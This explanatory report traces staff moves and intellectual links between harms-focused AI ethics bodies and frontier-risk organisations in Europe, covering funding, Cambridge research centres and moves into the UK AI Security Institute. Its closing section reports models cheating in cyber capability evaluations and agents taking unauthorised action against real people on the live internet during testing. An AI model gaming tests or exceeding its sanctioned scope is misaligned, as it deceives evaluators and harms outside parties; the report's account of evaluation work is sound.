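# Staff movement between AI ethics organisations and frontier-risk organisations in Europe

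## Two kinds of organisation and what counts as a move between them

Organisations that try to shape AI policy in Europe fall roughly into two groups. Harms-focused organisations study how AI systems now in use affect people's rights, treatment and livelihoods, a tradition usually called AI ethics. Frontier-risk organisations study severe or catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models, known in the field as frontier models, and belong to the AI safety tradition. Both groups employ researchers and policy staff and seek the attention of the same governments. Staff movement between them means leaving a job in one group for a job in the other, or moving into the other group's subject through a university or government post.

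The evidence on such movement is limited. Most of it comes from published biographies, job advertisements and announcements of new hires, which people and their employers write for their own purposes.

### Four organisations and some that fit neither label

The Ada Lovelace Institute is a harms-focused research institute in London. According to its page *Our funders*, it was established in early 2018 by the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds research on education, welfare and justice, together with eight other bodies, including the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Society and the trade association techUK. The foundation put in £5 million over five years, according to its notice *Azeem Azhar appointed to the board of Ada Lovelace Institute*, and still funds the institute. Other money has come from the Arts and Humanities Research Council, Luminate and the Health Foundation,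 and the MacArthur Foundation's grant record *Nuffield Foundation* lists a further $500,000 over two years from 2023. The Nuffield Foundation's *Ada Lovelace Institute* gives the institute's objectives for 2025–28, which concern how AI affects people and society, its use in the public sector, and the redistribution of power and opportunity. Another objective is to evaluate "incentives for managing AI risks", wording that a frontier-risk organisation could also use.

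AlgorithmWatch is a non-profit company in Berlin, founded in 2017, that works on the effects of automated decision-making. Its 2020 *Automating Society* report had a German edition and separate French, Spanish and Italian country issues, and AlgorithmWatch launched a Swiss organisation that November, according to its *Blog*. Its disclosures are the fullest of the four. Its *Transparency & Governance reporting* lists 26 employees and interns as of June 2026 and names every institution that supplied more than a tenth of its 2025 budget: the Alfred Landecker Foundation, Stiftung Mercator, the Schöpflin Stiftung and the German federal ministry for education and family affairs. No individual donor gave that much.

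On the frontier-risk side, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a think tank with an office in Whitehall, London's government district. It began in about 2020 and works on AI, biosecurity and how governments manage extreme risks in general. CLTR's recruitment pack *Appointment of Director of Operations* (2025) lists 17 staff and an annual budget of £3.5 million, funded by philanthropic grants. The largest grant on public record, described in Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience General Support*, was £4 million over three years, with an offer to match up to £3 million that CLTR raised elsewhere. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, made the grant under its programmes on advanced AI and pandemic preparedness.

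SaferAI is a French non-profit, founded in 2023, that specialises in AI risk management. It rates AI developers, helps to write technical standards and took part in work on the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. In a representative study, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frontier safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. These frameworks are the documents in which developers set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. SaferAI released ratings of this kind in July 2025, and the general technology press covered them in Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). SaferAI told the grant-making platform Manifund that it could not publish a detailed list of its funders, and described them only as institutional and private funders from the wider AI safety field.

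One of those backers is public. The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises on grants by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists recommended grants of $311,000 for SaferAI and $565,000 for CLTR. Part of each sum depends on the recipient finding matching donations.

None of the funders named above supports organisations in both groups. This suggests that the groups draw on separate pools of money. It may also mean that their jobs are funded separately, though that is an inference. The separation in funding is itself uncertain, because SaferAI keeps its list of funders private and AlgorithmWatch names only its larger backers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also supports work outside catastrophic risk. Its 2025 round had a Fairness Track, whose advisers recommended $1.8 million of the $34.33 million total, and one of the grants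 was $170,000 for a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell University.

Several organisations fit neither label well. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance in Europe and the United States, received a recommendation of $336,000 in the same 2025 round, but a grant is poor evidence of what an organisation mainly studies. Demos, a London think tank, approaches technology mostly through its effect on democracy. Interface, a Berlin think tank formerly named Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, covers subjects from semiconductors to platform regulation. Assigning these organisations to either group would add or remove moves purely because of the label. Someone who goes from AlgorithmWatch to interface, for example, stays within Berlin technology policy, and whether the change counts as a move between the two kinds of organisation depends on the job.

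### The disputes of 2023

The two traditions had disagreed for years before their dispute became widely known in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of frontier systems for at least six months. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* that some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers who were themselves trying to reduce AI's risks to society. They argued that the letter focused on speculative dangers and neglected harms the AI industry was already causing.

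The UK government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, which concentrated on frontier models, drew a similar complaint. Shortly before it opened, more than a hundred organisations and individuals wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in a letter co-organised by the Trades Union Congress. They called the summit a missed opportunity and said it had marginalised the workers and communities whom AI affects most.

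Much of this disagreement is about policymakers' attention. The critics feared that talk of future catastrophe would crowd out present harms. CLTR had the opposite worry, and on its *About* page it traces its founding to the way immediate political issues keep pulling policymakers away from long-term problems. Both arguments assume that ministers have limited time, but they differ over which subject loses out. A person could accept that both subjects matter and still have to decide which one a minister should spend time on next.

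Bristow and colleagues think the picture of two camps is largely false, because opinion on AI varies along more than one line and the communities share a good deal of ground. CLTR's description of itself gives this some support. It lists "unethical uses of AI" among the risks it works on, and names as influences both social justice and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Bristow and colleagues also warn about sorting, the process by which opinions gather into mutually exclusive groups. In a less sorted field, they argue, more people can act as "surprising validators", who say openly when the other side is right. People who have worked on both sides would be obvious candidates, which is one reason to care how many there are. However, the paper's material on the quarrel is mostly press coverage, blogs and social media posts, which show how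 people in the field talk about each other but don't count who has worked where.

### Direct moves, indirect moves and contact without a move

Counting requires a definition of crossing, and three different things can claim the name.

A direct move occurs when somebody leaves a job at one kind of organisation for a job at the other. For example, a policy researcher might resign from AlgorithmWatch to join SaferAI. Direct moves are the easiest kind to verify because both employers are known.

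In an indirect move, a person goes from one kind of organisation towards the other's subject through a third body, such as a university or a government institute. The most prominent such body in Europe is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government institute called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. Joining a government institute does not always count as an indirect move, because the same institute can employ one person to study how chatbots affect their users and another to test whether a model could help to build a weapon. Someone who leaves a harms-focused organisation to study chatbots' effects on users there has changed employer but not subject.

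Contact without a move means any link between the two sides in which people keep their employers, such as fellowships, commissions, board seats, joint papers and joint campaigns. In an early case, the first board of the Ada Lovelace Institute included Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher who had earlier helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. A board seat gives influence over strategy, and the Nuffield Foundation also expected board members to lead working groups, but Price did not change jobs.

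Some arrangements are hard to classify under these definitions. For example, CLTR places outside experts in government. An expert who returns from a secondment has had contact but has not moved, while one who resigns to become a civil servant has completed the first half of a possible indirect move. The same line in a biography could describe either case.

Writers in both traditions use the phrase "responsible AI", so the phrase alone does not show which kind of organisation it describes. Before founding SaferAI, Siméon Campos co-founded EffiSciences, which the OECD's profile *Siméon Campos* describes as an organisation that ran training in responsible AI. Classifying his career would therefore require finding out what EffiSciences taught.

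### Why a count of moves needs a denominator

If a researcher finds two direct moves from harms-focused to frontier-risk organisations, they need to know how many people changed jobs at all, and how many frontier-risk jobs those people could have taken, to judge whether two is a low number.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Sixty people leave harms-focused jobs over some period and stay in AI policy. One fifth of the AI policy jobs open to them are at frontier-risk organisations. If the kind of organisation made no difference to who went where, the expected number of moves would be the number of leavers times that share:

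60 × 1/5 = 12

Two observed moves would then be one sixth of the 12 that chance predicts. That would be a real shortage, because if each leaver independently had a one-in-five chance of crossing, two or fewer moves would occur only about once in 5,000 trials.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. The table varies them, and every number in it is invented.

| People whose next job is known | Share of open jobs at frontier-risk organisations | Moves expected by chance | Moves observed | Observed as a share of expected | Probability of so few moves by chance |
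|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 in 5 | 12 | 2 | one sixth | about 0.02% |
| 60 | 1 in 20 | 3 | 2 | two thirds | about 42% |
| 30 | 1 in 5 | 6 | 2 | one third | about 4% |
| 10 | 1 in 5 | 2 | 0 | none | about 11% |

In the second row, the same two moves are unremarkable because there were few frontier-risk jobs to take. In the third row, a researcher can trace only half of the sixty leavers, so the two moves should be compared with six expected moves. Comparing them with twelve would make the divide look twice as large as the evidence allows. With ten leavers, there would be no moves at all about one time in nine by chance.

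The share of jobs is the harder input to estimate, partly because it has changed so much. CLTR had a founding team of two until it made its first two hires. It then planned to reach six people by the summer of 2022, and it had 17 by May 2025. SaferAI did not exist before 2023. A person who left the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2020 could hardly have joined either one, so a single average share for the years since 2018 would overstate the early opportunities and understate the later ones. The share also depends on which jobs are open to a given person. CLTR's 2025 vacancy for a director of operations called for senior experience of finance, human resources and legal compliance, so counting it as open to an AI policy researcher would inflate the expected number of moves.

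Each direction of movement needs its own calculation because the leavers and vacancies differ. Finding a shortfall would not establish its cause. People may not apply, employers may not shortlist them, or their skills may not transfer. Pay and location could also produce a shortfall.

### What public biographies leave out

No published dataset of moves between harms-focused and frontier-risk organisations appears to exist. Studies of research networks come closest, but they record co-authorship, and co-authors may never have shared an employer or changed jobs. Counting moves therefore requires tracing individual careers, and the gaps in the public record of those careers mostly skew the count in one direction.

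Organisations usually remove people from their team pages when they leave, and few announce where a departing colleague has gone. Arrivals get more publicity. When CLTR announced its first two hires, it named their previous employers and posts, which is as good a record of a job change as the public sources offer. Junior staff may get no announcement from either organisation, so the visible moves are likely to be those of senior people.

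Biographies also change with the occasion. In April 2025 a Singapore government site for an AI conference published SCAI's *Siméon CAMPOS* (2025), which calls him founder and chief executive officer of SaferAI in its heading and executive director in its text. The OECD's undated profile repeats most of the same wording but calls him founder and board member, with no executive post. Because the earlier version survives, the two pages together make the sequence fairly clear. If a junior researcher had only one short biography, there would be nothing to compare it with, and a six-month post could be missed. Some biographies also omit dates. CSER's *Angus Mercer*, a profile of CLTR's chief executive on the site of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, puts a post at the UK Department for International Development after one at a London public affairs consultancy but gives no years, so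 readers cannot tell whether he moved straight from one to the other or held another job in between.

Each gap in the evidence matters more because these organisations are small. AlgorithmWatch's 26 people include interns, and CLTR's 17 include operations and fundraising staff, so each has fewer policy researchers who might move in a given year than its headcount suggests. If three people left such an organisation in a year and one could not be traced publicly, a third of that year's evidence would be missing.

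Public sources can therefore show that at least one person made a particular move, but not that nobody else did. A search would find no direct moves between two organisations if there were none, but also if the only people who moved were a few junior staff whom no surviving web page mentions.

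## Cambridge research centres that supplied people to both sides

The University of Cambridge is the earliest well-documented place where careers in AI policy spanned both AI ethics and frontier risk. Researchers there had dealings with the Ada Lovelace Institute before CLTR or SaferAI existed, and one of them later became CLTR's first head of AI policy. Several also wrote papers arguing that the field should not divide into two camps.

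### Two centres and a shared programme

The older of the two centres is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. CSER's *About us* dates its beginning to 2012 and names three founders: the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who also backs CLTR and SaferAI. Its first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015. CSER studies AI alongside biological risks, environmental risks and the management of extreme technological risk in general. Its AI work belongs to the frontier-risk tradition, but many of its staff have never worked on AI.

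In 2016 CSER launched a second centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), with £10 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. CFI had a wider remit from the start. Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy describes its subject as the opportunities and challenges of AI, "short-term as well as long-term", and lists partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Price became its academic director, so the same philosopher had a leading part in a centre on human extinction and in one that also studied privacy and bias. Because CFI's mixed remit fits neither label well, a researcher who leaves it for CLTR does not count as having moved from one kind of organisation to the other.

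The AI: Futures and Responsibility programme (AI:FAR) linked the two centres. Its stated aim is to shape the long-term impacts of AI, with particular attention to long-lasting or extreme effects, which puts it closer to the frontier-risk side. However, AI:FAR's *Research themes* records that during the COVID-19 pandemic its researcher Alexa Hagerty was preparing an article on inequality and the use of AI in the pandemic response, a subject that a harms-focused organisation would consider part of its remit. Her collaborators came from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, but the work did not involve a staff move.

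### A board seat and a research roadmap

Price joined the Ada Lovelace Institute's first board in 2018. The Nuffield Foundation's *First board members appointed to lead Ada Lovelace Institute* names an executive chair, Sir Alan Wilson, and four members chosen after open recruitment: Price; Alix Dunn, a social entrepreneur; Helen Margetts of the Oxford Internet Institute; and Hetan Shah, who then ran the Royal Statistical Society. The foundation gave both of Price's Cambridge roles in full, so it appointed a co-founder of CSER openly and did not treat the connection as a problem. None of the other members' biographies mentions work on extreme risks.

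Cambridge's larger contribution to the Ada Lovelace Institute was a research roadmap, *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019). All five authors worked at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), and the Nuffield Foundation funded the project. In the foreword, the foundation's chief executive, Tim Gardam, wrote that it had commissioned the roadmap partly to inform the institute's work programme and partly to shape the wider research agenda. CFI describes the purpose more narrowly, as informing the new institute's strategy.

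The institute's leaders also contributed to the roadmap. It lists Wilson, Margetts and Shah as reviewers, and Price among the people who gave the authors advice and comments. Of the five people in the board announcement, only Dunn is not credited.

The roadmap draws on a review of more than 100 academic papers and three workshops, each with at least twenty experts. It reports broad agreement on the main issues, such as bias, and on values such as fairness. However, people used these words in different senses, paid too little attention to conflicts between values, and had weak evidence about what the technology could do and what different parts of the public thought of it. Much of the roadmap concerns these conflicts. For example, an algorithm may make decisions more accurate on average but treat some groups unfairly, and using more personal data may improve a public service but reduce privacy.

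These are all topics for a harms-focused organisation. The authors covered only issues that had already emerged or were then emerging. In a footnote, they left the longer-term challenges of advanced AI to other groups, naming the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and suggested that someone should study how short-term and longer-term research could learn from each other. The centre had a mixed remit, but its staff kept this report firmly within one tradition because the client needed that.

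The extent of the roadmap's influence on the Ada Lovelace Institute is harder to establish. The institute discussed it a month after publication, in a passage on mapping and defining ethical terms, which confirms that staff had read it and thought it worth telling others about. But with so many advisers, the institute could have arrived at much the same programme without it.

### Three careers

Jess Whittlestone, the roadmap's lead author, is the clearest case of a person who worked for both sides. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI: Futures and responsibility* lists her as a senior research fellow from 2018 to 2021, and she became deputy director of AI:FAR. On 17 December 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) announced that she would join as its head of AI policy in March 2022, and a later CLTR notice confirms that she did. She had become a senior adviser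 at CLTR by 2026, according to the *Team* page of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI, which trains many people in frontier AI policy, counts her among its affiliates.

The subject of Jess Whittlestone's best-known publications changed over time. Her GovAI page features papers on regulating frontier models and on evaluations for extreme risks, whereas the roadmap dealt with questions about fairness and privacy. But she was already working on both subjects in 2019, the year of the roadmap, when she also co-wrote a paper on how to define transformative AI, meaning AI with very large effects on society. The dates therefore don't support reading the change as a conversion from one tradition to the other. A commission from the Nuffield Foundation accounts for her work on the roadmap's questions.

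Her career does not meet the definition of a direct move, since the Ada Lovelace Institute never employed her. It is an indirect move only if a commissioned report counts as a starting point, which stretches the term. CLTR's announcement mentioned her expertise in the long-term impacts of AI and her advice to government bodies, including the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, but left out the roadmap.

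The roadmap also lists Charlotte Stix among four people who gave research assistance. While studying for a doctorate at Eindhoven University of Technology, Stix later coordinated the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote the Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. Both pieces of work dealt largely with the ethics of AI, the first through a university and the second through a public institution. Neither was a job at a harms-focused organisation in the strict sense, so they show experience of the subject but do not count as the starting point of a direct move to a frontier-risk organisation.

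Elizabeth Seger moved towards frontier-risk work and then away from it. In 2020 she was first author of an Alan Turing Institute report on threats to informed decision-making in democracies, whose co-authors included Shahar Avin and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). An older CSER staff list names her as a research affiliate. She was also a research scholar at GovAI, and by 2026 she was a senior policy adviser at the Tony Blair Institute, which works on government policy of all kinds. GovAI's entry on her has no dates and names no other employer, so it shows that she worked at both GovAI and the Tony Blair Institute but not that she moved directly between them. Her departure from GovAI could be the first step in an indirect move towards harms-focused work, or simply a move into general policy.

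These three careers tie Cambridge more closely to frontier-risk organisations than to harms-focused ones. Cambridge provided the Ada Lovelace Institute with advice, through a board member and a report, but none of the three careers includes a documented job at a harms-focused organisation. The frontier-risk organisations gained an employee from Cambridge. Sophie Dannreuther, CLTR's director when it hired Whittlestone, also appears as a research affiliate on the same CSER list, and CSER's website carried a profile of Angus Mercer, CLTR's chief executive.

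Three people, all of them prominent, are too few to settle the pattern, though. The CSER list names 29 alumni, 20 of whom kept an affiliation with the centre, but it gives a later post for only one of the 29, Ó hÉigeartaigh, as programme director of AI:FAR. If a former research assistant had gone to AlgorithmWatch, the list would show only their name and old job title. Some alumni specialised in subjects other than AI, so they should be left out when calculating the share who moved.

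### Arguments against dividing the field

Some of these people were also debating the division between the two camps while they moved between posts. Most writers at the time called the camps "near-term" and "long-term", which correspond roughly to the harms-focused and frontier-risk traditions. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) had already proposed that the two factions reconcile and regroup around a different question, namely why people want to develop AI. Three more papers followed between 2019 and 2021, most of them by people with Cambridge connections.

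In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave, who directed CFI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, then executive director of CSER, argued that the split between the two camps is a mistake because their concerns are connected. They said people worried about the distant future should care about present policy, since the research directions, rules and collaborations that take hold now could affect how things turn out later. People working on present harms could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning.

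Two connected subjects can still compete for the same money. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collects reactions to that year's public warnings about extinction, several of which concerned limited resources. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher, pointed out that research funding and attention are limited, and the law professor Ryan Calo wanted them spent on privacy, bias and environmental damage because those things are already happening. Showing that biased algorithms today may have consequences in thirty years doesn't help a funder with one grant choose between projects.

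Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument also offers the two sides different things. It gives long-term researchers a reason to value present-day work when that work bears on the long term. But someone who works on an unfair benefits system may think that work matters whether or not it has any such bearing. This difference doesn't much weaken the narrower claim that each side could learn something useful from the other.

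A year later came a more analytical paper. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought the labels themselves were causing some of the hostility, because people used them to mean at least four different things:

- *Capabilities*: whether to study the AI systems that exist now or much more advanced ones.
- *Impacts*: whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further into the future.
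- *Certainty*: whether to work on problems that researchers understand fairly well or on more speculative ones.
- *Extremity*: whether to consider harms of every size or give priority to the largest.

A research question can concern present or future AI capabilities and immediate or long-term impacts, with degrees in between for each. For example, algorithms already in use might entrench inequality so deeply that nobody could reverse it. This question combines current capabilities with a long-term impact, so it falls between the two camps and both may neglect it. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their own research in roughly this area. They also charted several organisations by capabilities and impacts. AI Now, a research institute in New York, was in the corner for present systems and immediate effects. GovAI worked mainly on long-term impacts, from systems at every level of capability,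 and CFI covered a much wider range than either.

Prunkl and Whittlestone's best example of the confusion between near and long term is a dispute between Nick Bostrom and Oren Etzioni. Bostrom had warned that superhuman AI could threaten humanity. Etzioni, a computer scientist, replied by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two men really disagreed about whether working on the problem now was important and likely to achieve anything, and that the talk of near and long term hid this.

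Better definitions help with misunderstandings, but they do less for people who understand each other well and object to what the other side is doing. Sætra and Danaher describe critics who see AI risk as part of politics and power, and who regard even trying to measure separate risks objectively as a political act. Placing a research group on a chart would not answer someone who complains that the group has too much influence over governments. Prunkl and Whittlestone partly anticipated this, granting that a two-axis chart cannot capture people's deeper reasons and discussing moral disagreements such as whether to put the worst-off first. But they say little about influence and funding, which became central to the quarrel in 2023.

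A related essay, the Trust & Technology Initiative's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, proposed a horizon of five to fifteen years. It rests on the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on and hard to change once they are obvious. On this view, work on present harms tends to come too late, and work on human-level AI has too little evidence to work from. The proposal would give researchers from both traditions something to work on together, but each tradition would have to leave the subject it was set up to study.

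The third paper, *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021), dealt with policy more directly. Stix and Maas borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which the two sides could support the same decision for different reasons without settling their disagreement. Such agreements suit urgent practical problems where the underlying disagreement looks intractable. Stix and Maas's standard example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Matthijs Maas was a researcher at CSER when the paper appeared.

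Disinformation shows how this might work in AI policy. A harms-focused researcher may want rules against AI-generated falsehoods because they mislead voters now, while a frontier-risk researcher may want the same rules because a society that cannot agree on basic facts will cope badly with more dangerous systems later. They can back the same proposal without debating whose reason is better. Stix and Maas thought this approach could also work for military AI, norms about publishing research that others could misuse, and protecting people from hidden manipulation. They argued that policymakers would take a united community more seriously than quarrelling interest groups.

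Their historical evidence for that last point is thin. They cite nanotechnology, where a public quarrel in 2003 reduced the field to a caricature, and the scientists who helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles. But those scientists succeeded by keeping a high level of consensus on concrete policy goals, which doesn't show that people who begin as rivals can build such a consensus.

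Stix and Maas acknowledged weaknesses in their own proposal. Such an agreement may break when circumstances change, because nobody worked out its limits. For example, both sides might support a certification scheme with a fixed set of safety tests. If a new kind of model makes some of those tests useless, the two sides may want different replacements, and only then would they discover that they had wanted the scheme for incompatible purposes. An early compromise may also cut short a discussion that would have produced a better policy. The parties would also have agreed on very little if they settled only on a phrase like "responsible AI development".

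A more basic obstacle is that some people do not want the alliance. Sætra and Danaher quote the linguist Emily Bender, who described existential-risk campaigners as "not natural allies" of people concerned with present harms. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and the philosopher Émile Torres have linked longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, to an ideology rooted in eugenics. Anyone who agrees with Gebru and Torres has a reason to refuse even a proposal they like, since signing it would lend the other side credibility. Sætra and Danaher still thought a truce was possible on a few shared issues, such as audits of algorithms and bans on military uses, though perhaps unlikely.

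This objection is more serious than the weaknesses Stix and Maas listed, because the kind of agreement they propose needs willing parties before its wording matters. But the objection applies only to people who reject cooperation, and a joint policy does not need every critic to agree.

Of the six people who wrote these papers, Cave, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and Maas had worked at CFI or CSER by the time they published, and Stix had assisted on the CFI roadmap. Prunkl was at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Stix and Maas thanked Baum, Prunkl and Whittlestone for comments. None of the six wrote from a harms-focused organisation such as the Ada Lovelace Institute or AlgorithmWatch. The early case for bridging the divide thus came largely from one small circle, mostly people whose institutions already studied the long term. This may help to explain why their arguments had so little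 visible effect on the disputes of 2023, though it has no bearing on whether the arguments are sound.

### Cambridge since 2023

The two centres now belong to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which Cambridge launched in 2023 and which also houses a centre for human-inspired AI. CFI's executive director, Rachel Adams, founded the Global Centre on AI Governance. The institute says the Global Centre works on inclusive and equitable approaches to using and governing AI. This work is much closer to the harms-focused tradition than to the frontier-risk one. Cave remains CFI's academic director and co-directs the institute.

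Most of AI:FAR's leadership is also based at CFI. Ó hÉigeartaigh directs the programme and sits on GovAI's board. John Burden, a co-director of AI:FAR, is a former CSER researcher now at CFI, and Haydn Belfield, once CSER's academic project manager, is a research fellow there. Cambridge's specialists in AI risk seem to have gathered at CFI, where they work alongside a programme on AI, narratives and justice. Belfield and Kerry McInerney jointly chair a project on the global politics of AI that belongs to both programmes. Researchers from the two traditions therefore still have contact inside the university, without having to change employer.

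Leadership at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) has been less settled. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, funded a five-year director's post there, according to its grant record, *University of Cambridge*. Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, took the job in July 2023. By November 2024 CSER was looking for his successor. Its job listing, *Director (Fixed term)*, was for one year initially, to allow time to make the case for a permanent position. Sonja Amadae is now director, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* page.

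It is less clear that Cambridge still supplies staff to policy organisations than that its own researchers talk to each other. The best-documented move, Whittlestone's to CLTR, was in March 2022, and nothing comparable to the 2019 roadmap links the present centres to the Ada Lovelace Institute. Students may become the more important source of staff. The Institute for Technology and Humanity recently took on six new faculty members across its three centres, all with teaching duties, so more people may now study at Cambridge before joining either side. The funding is changing too, since the Leverhulme grant that created CFI was to last ten years from 2016.

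## From the Ada Lovelace Institute to the UK AI Security Institute

The clearest moves from a harms-focused organisation towards the frontier-risk side have been into the British government. Andrew Strait and Elliot Jones both worked at the Ada Lovelace Institute and later joined the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Jones as a research scientist. AISI is not itself a frontier-risk organisation, so these moves are at most indirect. Not all of its work concerns extreme risks, so even that description depends on what the two men study there.

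### Two careers

According to his Ada Lovelace Institute biography, Strait started in legal operations at Google, where he developed and applied moderation policies on subjects such as hate speech, terrorist content and child safety. He then became an ethics and policy researcher at DeepMind, where he managed internal AI ethics initiatives and oversaw the company's outside partnerships. At the Ada Lovelace Institute he was an associate director in charge of work on emerging technology and industry practice. His featured work there includes "Safety first?", a May 2024 post, written before he worked for AISI, about the role AISI should have in a wider UK system for governing AI.

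Jones came to the Ada Lovelace Institute from Demos, a London think tank, where he worked on the Online Safety Bill, disinformation and advertising transparency. According to his biography at the institute, he led research there on vaccine passports, contact tracing apps and the recommendation systems of public service broadcasters, and later worked on foundation models, the general-purpose AI models that many applications are built on. He was a summer fellow at GovAI in 2022, so he had contact with the frontier-risk field before he joined AISI.

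Both men's time at AISI is harder to document. Neither biography mentions AISI, so they don't show which team either man joined, and neither gives a leaving date. Strait's lists a report from October 2024 and Jones's lists one from July 2024, which suggests that each left after those dates, though an organisation may keep adding publications to a former employee's page.

A few other people link the two institutes. Merlin Stein, who co-wrote the Ada Lovelace Institute's report "Safe before sale", gave AISI and the University of Oxford as affiliations on a 2026 paper. Co-writing a report doesn't establish employment, so Stein may only have had contact with the Ada Lovelace Institute before taking a government post. Helen Margetts, a member of the Ada Lovelace Institute's first board, didn't move to AISI but has written a paper with its researchers while based at Oxford.

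No public biography appears to mention a move in the other direction, from AISI to the Ada Lovelace Institute or AlgorithmWatch. AISI has existed only since November 2023, so few of its staff have had time to leave, and junior staff who left would be hard to trace.

Most AISI staff with published career histories came by other routes. One research strategy manager, who works on societal resilience, previously worked on AI regulation in the science ministry, according to a Blavatnik School of Government biography. Xander Davies, who leads a red team that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses, is a computer scientist who chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, so two or three arrivals from the Ada Lovelace Institute would be a small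 share of its recruits, though their departure could be a large loss to a small policy team.

### Why knowledge of evaluations was useful in both places

AISI mainly evaluates AI models, using structured tests of what a model can do or what harm it may cause. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) examined such evaluations. It came from the programme on emerging technology and industry practice that Strait ran, and Jones's biography lists it among his work. The researchers reviewed the literature and, between January and April 2024, interviewed 16 experts from model developers, evaluation companies, universities and civil society.

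There is no agreement on what "evaluation" covers. Some use it only for testing a model and its outputs, while others include studying how people use the model and how it affects them, such as whether they rely on it too much and what it does to jobs. The Ada Lovelace Institute took the broader view, which let its staff treat AI's effects on society as part of the same technical subject as a model's capabilities.

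The report concentrates on two methods. Benchmarking scores a model on a standard set of questions or tasks so that evaluators can compare it with other models. The results are fragile because a small change in a prompt's wording can alter the model's answers. A developer may also have trained the model on the test questions, which the report compares to seeing an exam paper in advance. In red teaming, people attack a system to find its flaws. This can uncover problems that nobody wrote a question about, but it is slow and expensive, suitable experts are scarce, and reading harmful material can damage the testers' wellbeing.

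Some limits of evaluations would remain even if the tests improved. A company that builds on a foundation model can fine-tune it (train it further on specialised data), which may override the safety features that an evaluator checked. The users, the interface and the tools connected to a model also affect whether it causes harm. The institute therefore concluded that evaluations can't establish that a model is safe without other measures, such as incident reporting and monitoring after release.

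The remaining problems concerned power. Developers decided who could test their models and how much access testers got, and evaluators without an existing relationship with a company often got little access. Interviewees said test results did not always change a company's practices or its decision to release a model. People affected by AI systems had hardly any part in designing the tests. Among other things, the institute recommended more public participation, money for basic research into evaluation, and new powers for regulators, possibly including the power to block a release.

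It also ranked the ways governments could use evaluations at the time. Exploring risks came first, investigating a particular model or company second, and deciding whether a model may go on sale last. This cautious ranking suits an institute like AISI, which can explore and investigate but has no licensing power. Sixteen interviews are a reasonable way to find out which problems experienced evaluators run into, but not how common each problem was.

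Someone who had worked on this report would arrive at AISI knowing the main methods, their weaknesses and what officials hoped to get from them. Strait's experience at Google was also useful. In April 2025, AISI advertised for a *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist* with experience in "trust and safety", the industry's term for work such as content moderation, and the ability to present data to senior decision-makers.

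However, the same advertisement also listed significant experience of technical analysis in SQL and Python, and neither man's biography mentions programming. Knowledge of policy and evaluation may explain why AISI wanted Strait and Jones, but that doesn't mean most of their former colleagues could have made the same move.

### How testing has changed since 2024

A common quick test in 2024 was to ask a model hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically, a method AISI wrote about that September. Frontier models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks by running code and using other software. AISI's recent tests include multi-step simulated cyber-attacks. Researchers also read transcripts of an agent's work, since a final score does not show how the agent reached its result.

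The AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that an agent's measured ability changes with the amount of computing power evaluators let it use, so a low limit can make a model look less capable than it is. In July it said it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The Ada Lovelace Institute had warned about developers manipulating tests, but evaluators now also have to watch for cheating by the models.

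Testing can also cause harm directly. On 28 July 2026 AISI gave agents a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol took the rest. AISI later changed its testing environment's security.

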